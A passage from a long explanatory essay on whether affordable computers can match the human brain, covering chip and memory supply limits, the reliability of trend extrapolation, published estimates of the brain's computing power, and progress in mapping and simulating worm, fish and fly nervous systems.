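Supply has been the tighter limit in the short run. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, comes almost entirely from three companies, and Epoch AI thinks it was perhaps the main constraint on production in late 2025. An executive at Micron, one of the three, called the shortage the worst mismatch between supply and demand in 25 years. The same companies make memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and demand for AI chips drove up prices in all those industries in 2025. Wong and colleagues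 reported that in January 2026 makers of memory and processors still could not add capacity fast enough for their customers.

This is a setback for Moravec's version of the argument, in which ordinary people buy a brain's worth of computing for $1,000, because AI companies outbid households for the same parts. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* considers the possibility that access to the best AI models will similarly become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones, though it predicts that smaller models will soon match what the best can do now. Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025, so the 49% growth rate does not reflect the shortage's effect on prices in 2026.

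A shortage is not a permanent limit, because high prices pay for new factories. But TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, with no shortcuts. Wong and colleagues warn that the supply of factory equipment may be the next constraint.

### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

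Statisticians can test extrapolation by forecasting from the data available in some past year and comparing the forecast with what happened. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it falls by a fixed average amount, plus or minus a random amount whose effect is permanent, so later years don't tend to make up for a bad one.

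In the simplest version of the model, a forecaster has m years of past data, looks h years ahead, and faces a typical yearly surprise of size s. The typical error in the logarithm of the forecast is then about

s × √(h + h²/m).

The first term under the root represents the accumulated effect of future surprises. The second comes from estimating the average rate from limited data, since even a small error in that rate throws the forecast off more with each year. The second term exceeds the first once the forecast covers more years than the data. In the full model, surprises also carry over partly from one year to the next, which makes all the errors larger.

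Suppose there are 20 years of data, the typical surprise is 0.2 (about 20% a year), and computing per dollar doubles every 2.1 years.

| Years ahead | Typical error in computing per dollar | Typical error in the date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Factor of 1.6 | 1.5 years |
| 10 | Factor of 2.2 | 2 years |
| 30 | Factor of 6 | 5 years |
| 48 | Factor of 13 | 8 years |

The last row gives the wait at that rate of doubling if the brain needs 10^21 operations per second. An error of eight years is small compared with the decades by which the wait varies with estimates of the brain's computing power. If the model holds, then, Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts were more vulnerable to findings in neuroscience than to irregular technical progress.

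The model assumes, however, that the average rate of progress stays the same, and past data can't confirm that for a technology approaching a limit. Farmer and Lafond show that costs in many industries have behaved like a random walk with drift over the periods on record, but not that the drift continues once a technology reaches a physical limit. Extending the price trend by ten years means four or five more doublings. Energy efficiency alone can still double seven or eight times, so that forecast is reasonable as long as factories can meet demand. Extending the trend by 48 years means 23 doublings, more than conventional chips can deliver at today's electricity prices. The table's error factor of 13 is much too small for the 48-year forecast because it leaves out the chance that progress slows near a physical limit, which is the most likely way for the forecast to fail.

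Wright's law, a rival to Moore's law, would make the danger greater. It ties progress to experience instead of time, with cost falling by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a comparison in which Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is expected while production grows exponentially, because the running total then doubles at regular intervals and both laws predict the same curve.

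Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production levels off. Manufacturers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Suppose that output settled at 10 million a year because buyers ran out of money or electricity. The total number shipped would double after two years, then after another four, then eight, then sixteen. Under Wright's law, each doubling brings the same improvement, so progress would keep slowing down even though chips had reached no physical limit. Under Moore's law, progress would continue at the old rate.

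## How much computing a brain is worth

Conventional chips could probably get a $1,000 computer to 2 × 10^16 operations per second, Kurzweil's figure for the brain, but not to 10^21. A forecaster therefore needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, but published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^43.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reviewed these estimates and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked what speed would be enough for a computer to do any task a human brain can, given the right software. His question did not cover consciousness or personal identity.

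### Counting signals across synapses

Most authors use the method Horgan criticised, multiplying the number of synapses by pulses per second and by operations per pulse. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did this in 1989, as did Bostrom and Kurzweil in the 1990s.

| Estimate | Synapses | Pulses per second at each | Operations per pulse | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
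| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | About 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

The older estimates are based on far too many pulses. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but pulses use energy, and the brain has little to spare. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who calculated that if every neuron averaged 1.8 pulses per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 per second, more than the whole body does. Kurzweil's 200 is therefore at least a hundred times too high. This error made his figure for the brain too large, though critics usually say it is too small.

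Carlsmith's low figure of one operation per pulse is based on a simple model of a synapse. A pulse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount called the synaptic weight, and a computer can imitate that with one addition. The addition need not be very precise. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough. His high figure of 100 operations allows for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over time, which one engineer estimated would take 40 operations to imitate, and leaves a margin for randomness and other complications.

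Learning adds fairly little to the computing required. The usual method of training an artificial network adds about as much computing as running it takes, and several of Carlsmith's experts thought that the brain's learning would add a similar amount. Simulating the growth of a new synapse might take many operations, but new synapses form rarely. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks.

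These estimates assume that a synapse needs no computation while no pulse is arriving. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, so the lowest estimate for this method equals the highest estimate for Carlsmith's. He thinks good programming could avoid most of the idle updates.

Carlsmith also answers Bray's objection that such models leave out proteins, glial cells, hormones and blood flow. A process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. Many of the other signals are slow or imprecise. Changes in blood flow, for instance, take hundreds of milliseconds and affect whole groups of neurons at once. Glial cells are about as numerous as neurons,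 but by one estimate neurons use 96% of the energy in the brain's grey matter.

Slow chemistry also lowers the earlier estimate for Bray's synapse, which assumed that every protein count is updated a thousand times a second. Much of the chemistry inside a synapse takes seconds. If one update per second were enough for most proteins, the total would fall about a thousandfold, to between 5 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^17. A few processes, such as the rush of calcium into a synapse, are much faster and would need more frequent updates.

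Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the probability that a computer would need more than 10^21 below 10%. He says that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also noticed that some experts accept a simple model until somebody shows that it fails, while others assume that every detail matters until shown otherwise. Neuroscientists can rarely prove either point, because they seldom know what task a given circuit performs. Much of the disagreement between Kurzweil and Bray is about which side has the burden of proof.

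### What a single neuron does

Counting synapses gives little information about how a neuron combines its inputs. Most synapses sit on dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives signals. In simple models, a neuron adds up all its inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. But real dendrites can produce their own electrical spikes, so a branch may respond to a group of inputs quite differently than it does to each input alone.

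In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported recording electrical activity in the dendrites of human neurons, using slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. In cells from the second and third layers, they found calcium-driven spikes that were largest when the input only just exceeded the threshold and got weaker as the input grew stronger. In a computer model, a dendrite with such spikes could calculate "exclusive or", responding when either of two inputs is active but not when both are. No single unit that adds its inputs and applies a threshold can do that.

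The result refutes the old picture of the neuron as a single threshold switch, but it barely changes the amount of computing involved, because three connected threshold units can calculate "exclusive or" in a few operations.

Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith and later co-founded Anthropic, suggested a more general reason why imitating dendrites might take little extra computing. Because dendrites branch like a tree, they cannot have more separate thresholds than inputs, which limits how much computing they can add. For example, if each addition takes one operation and each threshold takes ten, a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no dendrites needs 1,010 operations. If the inputs are instead grouped into ten branches of 100, each with its own threshold, and the neuron adds the ten results before applying its final threshold, the total rises to only 1,120.

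This argument works best for a model that updates all the inputs at every time step. Carlsmith counts only the computation needed to process pulses, and a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives about one pulse per millisecond. If a computer also had to check 100 branches every millisecond, the branches would account for most of the computation and could raise the total a hundredfold or more.

The best evidence that matching a brain takes much more computing comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who published their paper in 2021 after releasing a preprint that Carlsmith discusses. They studied a detailed simulation of one large neuron from the fifth layer of the cortex. They sent random pulses into its 1,278 synapses, recorded its output, and trained artificial networks to predict that output to the millisecond. In the preprint, the network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels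 each, and it explained 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The difficulty therefore came from these receptors, whose effect depends on the voltage around them and lasts unusually long.

Carlsmith calculated how much computing the network needs. Each layer takes input from 35 time steps, so the first layer needs 1,278 × 35 × 128 multiplications, or 5.7 million, and the other six need 3.4 million between them. The total rounds up to ten million multiplications per millisecond. Each is followed by an addition, so one neuron requires 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and 10^11 neurons require 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

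| Model of one neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in an artificial network | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Simplified model with two equations | 13 per millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations, without dendrites | 120 per 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |
| Beniaguev's seven-layer network | 2 × 10^7 per millisecond | 2 × 10^21 |
| The detailed simulation it imitates | Perhaps 10^10 per millisecond | 10^24 |

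The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, and Carlsmith thinks that running them for every neuron would already take more computing power than the brain's tasks require. Eugene Izhikevich argues that his two-equation model reproduces the same firing patterns with about a hundredth of the computation.

The estimate of 2 × 10^21 is probably too high. Beniaguev and colleagues called their network an upper limit, because a smaller one might do equally well. The calculation also treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, although more than half of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum with about fifteen inputs each. And a system can be hard to predict without doing anything useful. Carlsmith points out that nobody could use a hurricane as a supercomputer, even though forecasters may need one to predict it.

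In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell with a much smaller model, an artificial neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. Its slowly fading internal memories suit the behaviour of real dendrites better than the earlier design did. If each number takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the model needs 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^18 for the brain. That is a thousand times lower than the figure from the seven-layer network, though still twenty times the top of Carlsmith's range. The difference between the two networks shows how much such estimates depend on the designer's ingenuity.

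### Dettmers's figure and Byrnes's reply

Ten years before he argued that chips had stopped improving, Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. In his view, spikes in the dendrites make a single neuron about as complex as a whole convolutional network, a kind of artificial network that recognises images by passing small filters over them. He reached his estimate by multiplying six factors.

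| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10^10 | 8.6 × 10^10 |
| Updates per second | 200 | 1.7 × 10^13 |
| Synapses per neuron | 10,000 | 1.7 × 10^17 |
| Recent time steps for each synapse | 5 | 8.6 × 10^17 |
| Dendrite branches per neuron (50 dendrites with 5 each) | 250 | 2.2 × 10^20 |
| Recent time steps for each branch | 5 | 1.1 × 10^21 |

The first three factors are much like Kurzweil's, except for a larger number of synapses. The other three multiply the total by more than 6,000, and the estimate goes wrong there.

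Byrnes replied in 2021 that the numbers of synapses and branches should be added instead of multiplied. Multiplying them implies a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch. But nearly all of a neuron's synapses lie outside any given branch, and they affect that branch only through their combined result, such as whether a neighbouring dendrite has spiked. A computer can therefore update the synapses first and then the branches. For one neuron, that takes 10,000 + 250 updates instead of 10,000 × 250, which is 244 times fewer.

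He made two further corrections. Dettmers pairs each of the last five time steps at a synapse with each of the last five at a branch, which multiplies the work by 25. A program could instead store the neuron's current state and update it at each step, without recalculating the past. Byrnes also noted that most synapses have received no pulse for hundreds of milliseconds, which reduces the work by roughly another factor of ten. Together the three corrections reduce the total by a factor of about 60,000, and Byrnes put the reduction at 50,000. Dividing Dettmers's total by 50,000 gives 2 × 10^16, but Byrnes asked readers not to treat this as his own estimate, since finding mistakes in one calculation does not establish the right answer. In December 2025 he wrote that he was more confident than ever in the criticism.

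Byrnes is right about the multiplication. Electrical current in a dendrite flows between neighbouring segments, so the work of simulating it grows with the number of segments, not the number of possible pairs. Dettmers's five time steps also cover too little time. He chose five because the brain takes 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object, which is about five frames of ordinary video, but at 200 updates per second, five steps last only 25 milliseconds.

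Dettmers could still be right that a brain needs 10^21, because he called his estimate a lower bound and listed a dozen mechanisms that it leaves out, including signals that travel backwards into the dendrites, chemical reactions among proteins, and changes in which genes a neuron uses. But estimating how much computing these mechanisms add would require counting the variables and updates for each one, and the slow ones may add little, as Bray's proteins do if they need updating only once a second.

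He also argued that evolution would have removed any waste from an organ that uses so much energy. He cited evidence that each species has about as many neurons as its diet can support. This makes it likely that the brain uses its calories well. But what is easy for a cell may be hard for a computer, and vice versa. A protein uses almost no energy to change shape, for example, while a chip can need thousands of operations to simulate the change. An energy-efficient brain could therefore take a lot of computation to simulate, even if a well-designed program could do everything it does with much less.

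### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, instead of counting synapses. He chose it because scientists know roughly what it does. It detects edges and movement in an image and sends the results to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Moravec's robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a million detections ten times a second take 10^9 instructions per second. He took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him 10^14 instructions per second for the brain.

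Kurzweil made similar calculations from other brain regions. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10^8 calculations per second, which scales up to 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. Lloyd Watts's model of the auditory system gave him 10^14.

This method measures what a piece of brain achieves, so irrelevant biological detail can't inflate the answer. But it works only if the program does everything the tissue does. Moravec's figure amounts to 1,000 instructions per second for each nerve fibre. Some recent artificial networks that predict how retinal cells respond to natural images use at least ten million operations per second per cell, and scaling up to the whole brain would give 10^18 or more operations per second.

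The larger networks may use more computation than they need. Carlsmith cites a 2016 talk in which the neuroscientist Markus Meister described a very simple model of how retinal cells respond to a film of natural scenes. The model's predictions had a correlation of 80% with the real responses. The cells' responses to two showings of the same film had a correlation of only 85% to 90% with each other, so the simple model left little unexplained apart from the cells' own variability.

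Even a perfect model of the retina might be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, because signals in the retina flow almost entirely in one direction and the retina does little of the learning that the cortex does. Carlsmith gives estimates based on the retina less weight than the synapse count.

Language models now allow a similar calculation for some of the brain's more advanced abilities. A model that uses 100 billion adjustable numbers to produce each token (a word or part of a word), and produces 50 tokens a second, performs about 10^13 operations per second, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range. This suggests that writing text or code need not take more computing than that, at least where the model does the job as well as a person. The estimate does not cover skills that such models lack, and training the models took vastly more computing than running them.

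AI Impacts, a research group, compared how fast brains and computers move information. It estimated that signals cross between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 connections in the brain each second. The computers it looked at could perform about 600 floating-point operations in the time they took to follow one connection in a standard test. If brains had the same ratio, they would be equivalent to between 10^16 and 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Brains may have a different ratio, because engineers chose the computers' ratio to suit their customers and evolution had different constraints.

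### What 20 watts can pay for

A brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how much it can do. Sandberg describes a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that accounts for all 20 watts. A neuron uses about 10^-10 joules to produce a pulse, and the pulse's arrival at a synapse uses about 10^-14. If 10^11 neurons each fire once a second, the pulses take 10 watts, and their arrivals at 10^15 synapses take another 10. This roughly supports the top of Carlsmith's range for the number of signals. A brain in which every synapse received 100 pulses a second would need about 2,000 watts.

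Physics sets a higher and much looser limit. Erasing a bit at body temperature, 310 kelvin, must cost at least

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules.

Dividing 20 watts by this gives about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. (Sandberg prints 1.3 × 10^-21 joules and 1.6 × 10^22 operations, a little more than twice as many.) A real brain cannot come close to this limit, because the arrival of one pulse at a synapse uses over three million times the minimum energy. Sandberg also discusses a simple mathematical model of neurons in which each pulse loses about one bit of information. In that model, a whole brain loses only 10^11 bits per second, and erasing them at the physical minimum would take less than a billionth of a watt.

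Several of Carlsmith's experts were confident that a computer would not need more FLOP/s than the number of bits the brain has enough energy to erase each second. He thinks this is likely but not certain. The limit applies only to the information a brain erases, and a process can take many operations to simulate without erasing any. Water molecules in a glass collide without erasing information, yet a computer that tracked each of them would need an astronomical number of operations. The limit is therefore a good basis for estimating how much useful work the brain does, but a poor one for estimating how much computing it would take to simulate the brain's physics.

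Lawrence Krauss used the brain's energy consumption to argue in the opposite direction. In 2015 he wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity used. He put the brain's consumption at 10 watts, so computers would have to become 10^12 times more efficient to match it, which takes about 40 doublings. He estimated that their efficiency doubled every three years, and at that rate matching the brain would take about 120 years. Krauss doubted that engineers could achieve so many doublings without changing how computers work.

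Sandberg replied that the answer depends almost entirely on how much computing power the brain is assumed to have, and Krauss did not explain his assumption. The average computer of the time used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so 10 terawatts could power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 10^22 with efficient graphics chips. Both figures are far above most estimates for the brain. Sandberg also disputed Krauss's pace of efficiency gains, citing a historical doubling time of 1.57 years, which would shorten the wait to 63 years. Krauss has been closer on the pace, since the efficiency of leading AI chips has recently doubled every 2 to 2.7 years.

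More recent chips show how much the brain's figure matters. Ho and colleagues estimate that chips from 2023 could perform about 2.4 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule.

| If the brain needs | Power with 2023 chips | Power at the limit for conventional chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 operations per second | 43 watts | 0.2 watts |
| 2 × 10^16 | 850 watts | 4 watts |
| 4 × 10^20, Krauss's implied figure | 17 megawatts | 85 kilowatts |

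If Carlsmith's central figure is right and 4-bit numbers are good enough, computers had nearly matched the brain's efficiency by 2023. If Krauss's figure is right, conventional chips will never match it, and he was correct that engineers would need a different kind of computer. Even then, the 17 megawatts needed is a small part of what a large AI data centre already uses. Krauss's 120 years is the wait for a computer that thinks using as little power as a person, and one that uses more power could come much sooner.

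### What FLOP/s measures

These methods give such different answers partly because they measure different things. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to carry the same traffic. But it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals", and the engineer cannot tell from the steel bridge what the smallest sufficient number is.

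Counting a machine's parts can greatly overstate its computing power. NVIDIA's V100 chip, for example, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked, and assumed one operation per transistor per cycle, would estimate its speed at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real speed is about 10^14 FLOP/s, or 200,000 times less, because each useful operation takes many transistors. If neurons also work together in large groups to represent a single quantity, as many neuroscientists think, then counting synapses could overstate the brain's computing power in the same way.

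Closer study of the parts might not reveal the error. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of a 1970s microprocessor, in which they could observe and change every component. They found interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information. People know the V100's true speed because they designed it to do arithmetic and can count the results, but nobody has a comparable list of the brain's basic operations.

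A brain tested the way engineers test a computer would get an absurdly low score. A person with pencil and paper takes many seconds to multiply two long decimal numbers, which is well below one FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the same brain molecule by molecule could take 10^43 FLOP/s. Both figures reflect how inefficient brains and computers are at doing each other's work.

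FLOP/s therefore measures how much computing it takes to imitate a brain in a particular way, not a quantity that scientists could find inside the brain by looking harder. This supports the critics who say that it is the wrong unit for a neuron. The estimates are still useful, because someone who wants to build a machine that imitates a brain has to supply that much computing. If a model running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs every task that a person can, then 10^15 is enough, whatever neurons are doing. That would not show that 10^15 is necessary, and Carlsmith admits throughout that it is easier to argue that some amount is enough than that anything less would fail.

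A computer that matches the brain would also need enough memory. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has all the memory it needs and can reach it quickly, which Dettmers says modern chips cannot do. At one byte per synapse, the weights of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A GB300 can perform about five times Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, but it has less than 0.3 terabytes of fast memory. Storing every synapse's weight in fast memory would take between 350 and 3,500 of these chips, even though one of them is fast enough.

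An AI designer can try to avoid that computation by finding a program that works without most of the synapses. Someone who wants to copy a particular person has less freedom, because the synaptic weights may hold that person's memories. Most participants in the 2007 workshop on brain emulation favoured levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Even the lowest of these figures is ten times the upper end of Carlsmith's range.

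## What a digital copy of a brain would need

To upload a brain, someone would need a fast enough computer and would also have to know what to run on it. Jones and Bray think the missing information extends down to the molecules. Since they first made that case, neuroscientists have mapped the entire brain of a fruit fly, synapse by synapse, and built simulations from the map whose results test part of their claim.

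### Mapping, recording and modelling

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides brain emulation into three tasks. To map a brain's structure, researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The resulting map is called a connectome. To record activity, researchers measure when neurons fire in a living animal, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a cell is active. To model the brain, they write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its synapses change with experience, then adjust the numbers in the equations until the model's activity matches the recordings.

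A connectome lacks most of the numbers a digital copy of a brain would need. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists much that it omits, including each synapse's delay and exact strength and the electrical properties of each neuron.

Recordings of neural activity could fill the gap, but nobody has captured more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons and about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain. They usually take between 1 and 30 readings a second, which is too slow to catch most single pulses. Electrodes catch them, but only in a few thousand neurons at a time. Mapping requires a dead brain, so researchers who want both kinds of data from one animal have to record first and slice the brain afterwards, and very few such datasets exist.

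The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reserves "emulation" for a model that produces the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions. An emulation would have the memory, or would answer that it had none.

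### Worms and fish

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, after fifteen years of work that included tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens. Forty years later nobody has emulated the worm faithfully, and critics of brain emulation often bring this up. Schons answers in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the worm is unusually hard to record, because it bends and twists as it crawls and no software can keep track of all its neurons.

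The worm's wiring is also a poor guide to how its signals travel. In one experiment, researchers stimulated single neurons in the head with light and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often flowed differently from what the connectome predicted, because worm neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they share no synapse with. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

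Several teams have nonetheless built partial models of worms and of young zebrafish, which have about 100,000 neurons and transparent bodies.

| Model | What it includes | What it leaves out | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm, since 2011 | The worm's connectome and a physical body | Feedback from body to neurons; measured values for most ion channels | Basic crawling |
| BAAIWorm, 2024 | 136 detailed neurons, 96 muscles and simple surroundings | More than half of the neurons; signalling by neuropeptides | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
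| Simeon and colleagues, 2024 | Artificial networks trained on recordings from 284 worms | Cell biology, senses and body | Neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead |
| Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2024 | About 3,000 zebrafish neurons and their wiring | Individual pulses; the rest of the brain | How strongly neurons respond to eye position |
| simZFish, 2024 | A visual circuit made of pooled neurons, and a swimming body | Individual neurons | Holding position in moving water, also in a robot |
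| Immer and colleagues, 2025 | An artificial network trained on video of one fish's brain | Wiring, senses and body | Brain activity over short periods |

Matching recorded activity is weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism. BAAIWorm's builders adjusted the strengths of its synapses, which they had not measured, until the model's activity resembled the recordings. Other sets of strengths might have matched equally well. Predicting activity without modeling the mechanism also takes a lot of data. If errors kept shrinking at the rate Simeon and colleagues found, predicting about two minutes of activity instead of 14 seconds would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

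The eye-position model is better evidence that neurons' behavior can be predicted from their wiring. Vishwanathan and colleagues used the connections in one fish to correctly predict how position sensitivity was distributed among groups of neurons in 20 others.

A larger test is in preparation. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one young zebrafish while it reacted to moving patterns and flashes of light, then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the connectome, or wiring map, to be ready in 2026. Modellers can then use it to measure how much of the recorded activity the fish's own wiring explains.

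### A fly's brain without its chemistry

The most informative simulation so far is the one that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built from a fruit fly connectome with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, which obeys two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / 20 ms and dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

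Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has recently received. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells if the upstream neuron excites its targets, and falls by the same amount if it inhibits them. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The team adjusted only the 0.275. They took the number of synapses from the connectome, used software to guess from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and took the other values from earlier work.

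They then switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, and in every run activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 responded strongly in only one of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

The model also predicted the results of experiments. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and checked which ones made the proboscis move. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of those caused it, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, though predicting no movement for every type would have been right about 87%. Across all 164 predictions tested, 91% were correct, or 84% without this experiment.

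One surprising prediction was that a class of taste neurons suppresses feeding. Earlier work had linked these neurons to attraction to mildly salty food, but experiments confirmed the prediction.

Some of the model's failures also help show what a digital copy would need. A cell type called Usnea strongly affects feeding in real flies but not in the model. When the team blocked a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides (small proteins that act as slow chemical signals), the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The model leaves out neuropeptides, along with the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between cells, hunger and other internal states, and all learning. Its neurons fire only when something stimulates them, so it cannot reproduce the effect of a cell that works by interrupting background activity. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons.

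### The fly that Eon announced

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual insect walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team combined Shiu's brain model with a published model of the fly's visual system and a published virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, reads a few output neurons and moves the body.

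A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon Systems used a handful in its simulated fly, including two for steering, one for forward speed, one for grooming and MN9 for feeding. These neurons switch on separate controllers, which other researchers had trained to imitate the movements of real flies. Eon chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the controllers. The visual system barely influences what the simulated fly does. Eon compares the arrangement to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

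Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the controllers produce the walking. They would turn even badly timed signals from the brain model into a tidy step, and the virtual world is so simple that the fly may never face a real choice. On this view, a test of an emulation has to check that its neurons fire in the patterns seen in a living fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* gives an example. A fly's brain contains a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns, and an upload should show the same patch.

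Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, she and her colleagues connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The virtual fly walked, even though the simulated nervous system was that of an animal without legs.

The two systems may differ in whether their connections were trained. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also trained its connections by reinforcement learning, but Eon's own account describes settings chosen by hand. This matters because a trained translator can make almost any source of signals look useful. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* said the paper needed its own control, such as a random network in place of the worm's. Another noted that worms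 also move rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might actually help produce a walking rhythm.

Philip Shiu, who leads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, wrote that he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* The video adds little to what Shiu's earlier paper showed, and it lacks that paper's control, a comparison with shuffled wiring.

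Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a better map in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), counts 166,691 proofread neurons, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. Modellers can now follow signals from the senses to the motor neurons without putting an artificial controller in between. The first popular demonstrations, in which hobbyists had the virtual fly play video games, did not do this. Mineault looked at the code he could find and concluded that the connectome contributed little to the fly's play. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had been overtrained on a single song and hardly used its eyes.

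### Mice and people

The Blue Brain project shows that a detailed simulation of brain tissue need not be an emulation. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the project in 2005, and in 2009 he said that a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2015 his team published a model of a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons in more than 200 electrical and anatomical types. The team had no connectome, so they placed the synapses using rules inferred from tissue samples. The model reproduced several patterns of activity seen in living cortex, including a switch between synchronised and irregular firing. It had no body or behaviour, and that version could not learn. The project closed at the end of 2024, and one reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls it a failure that should serve as a lesson about adding detail for its own sake.

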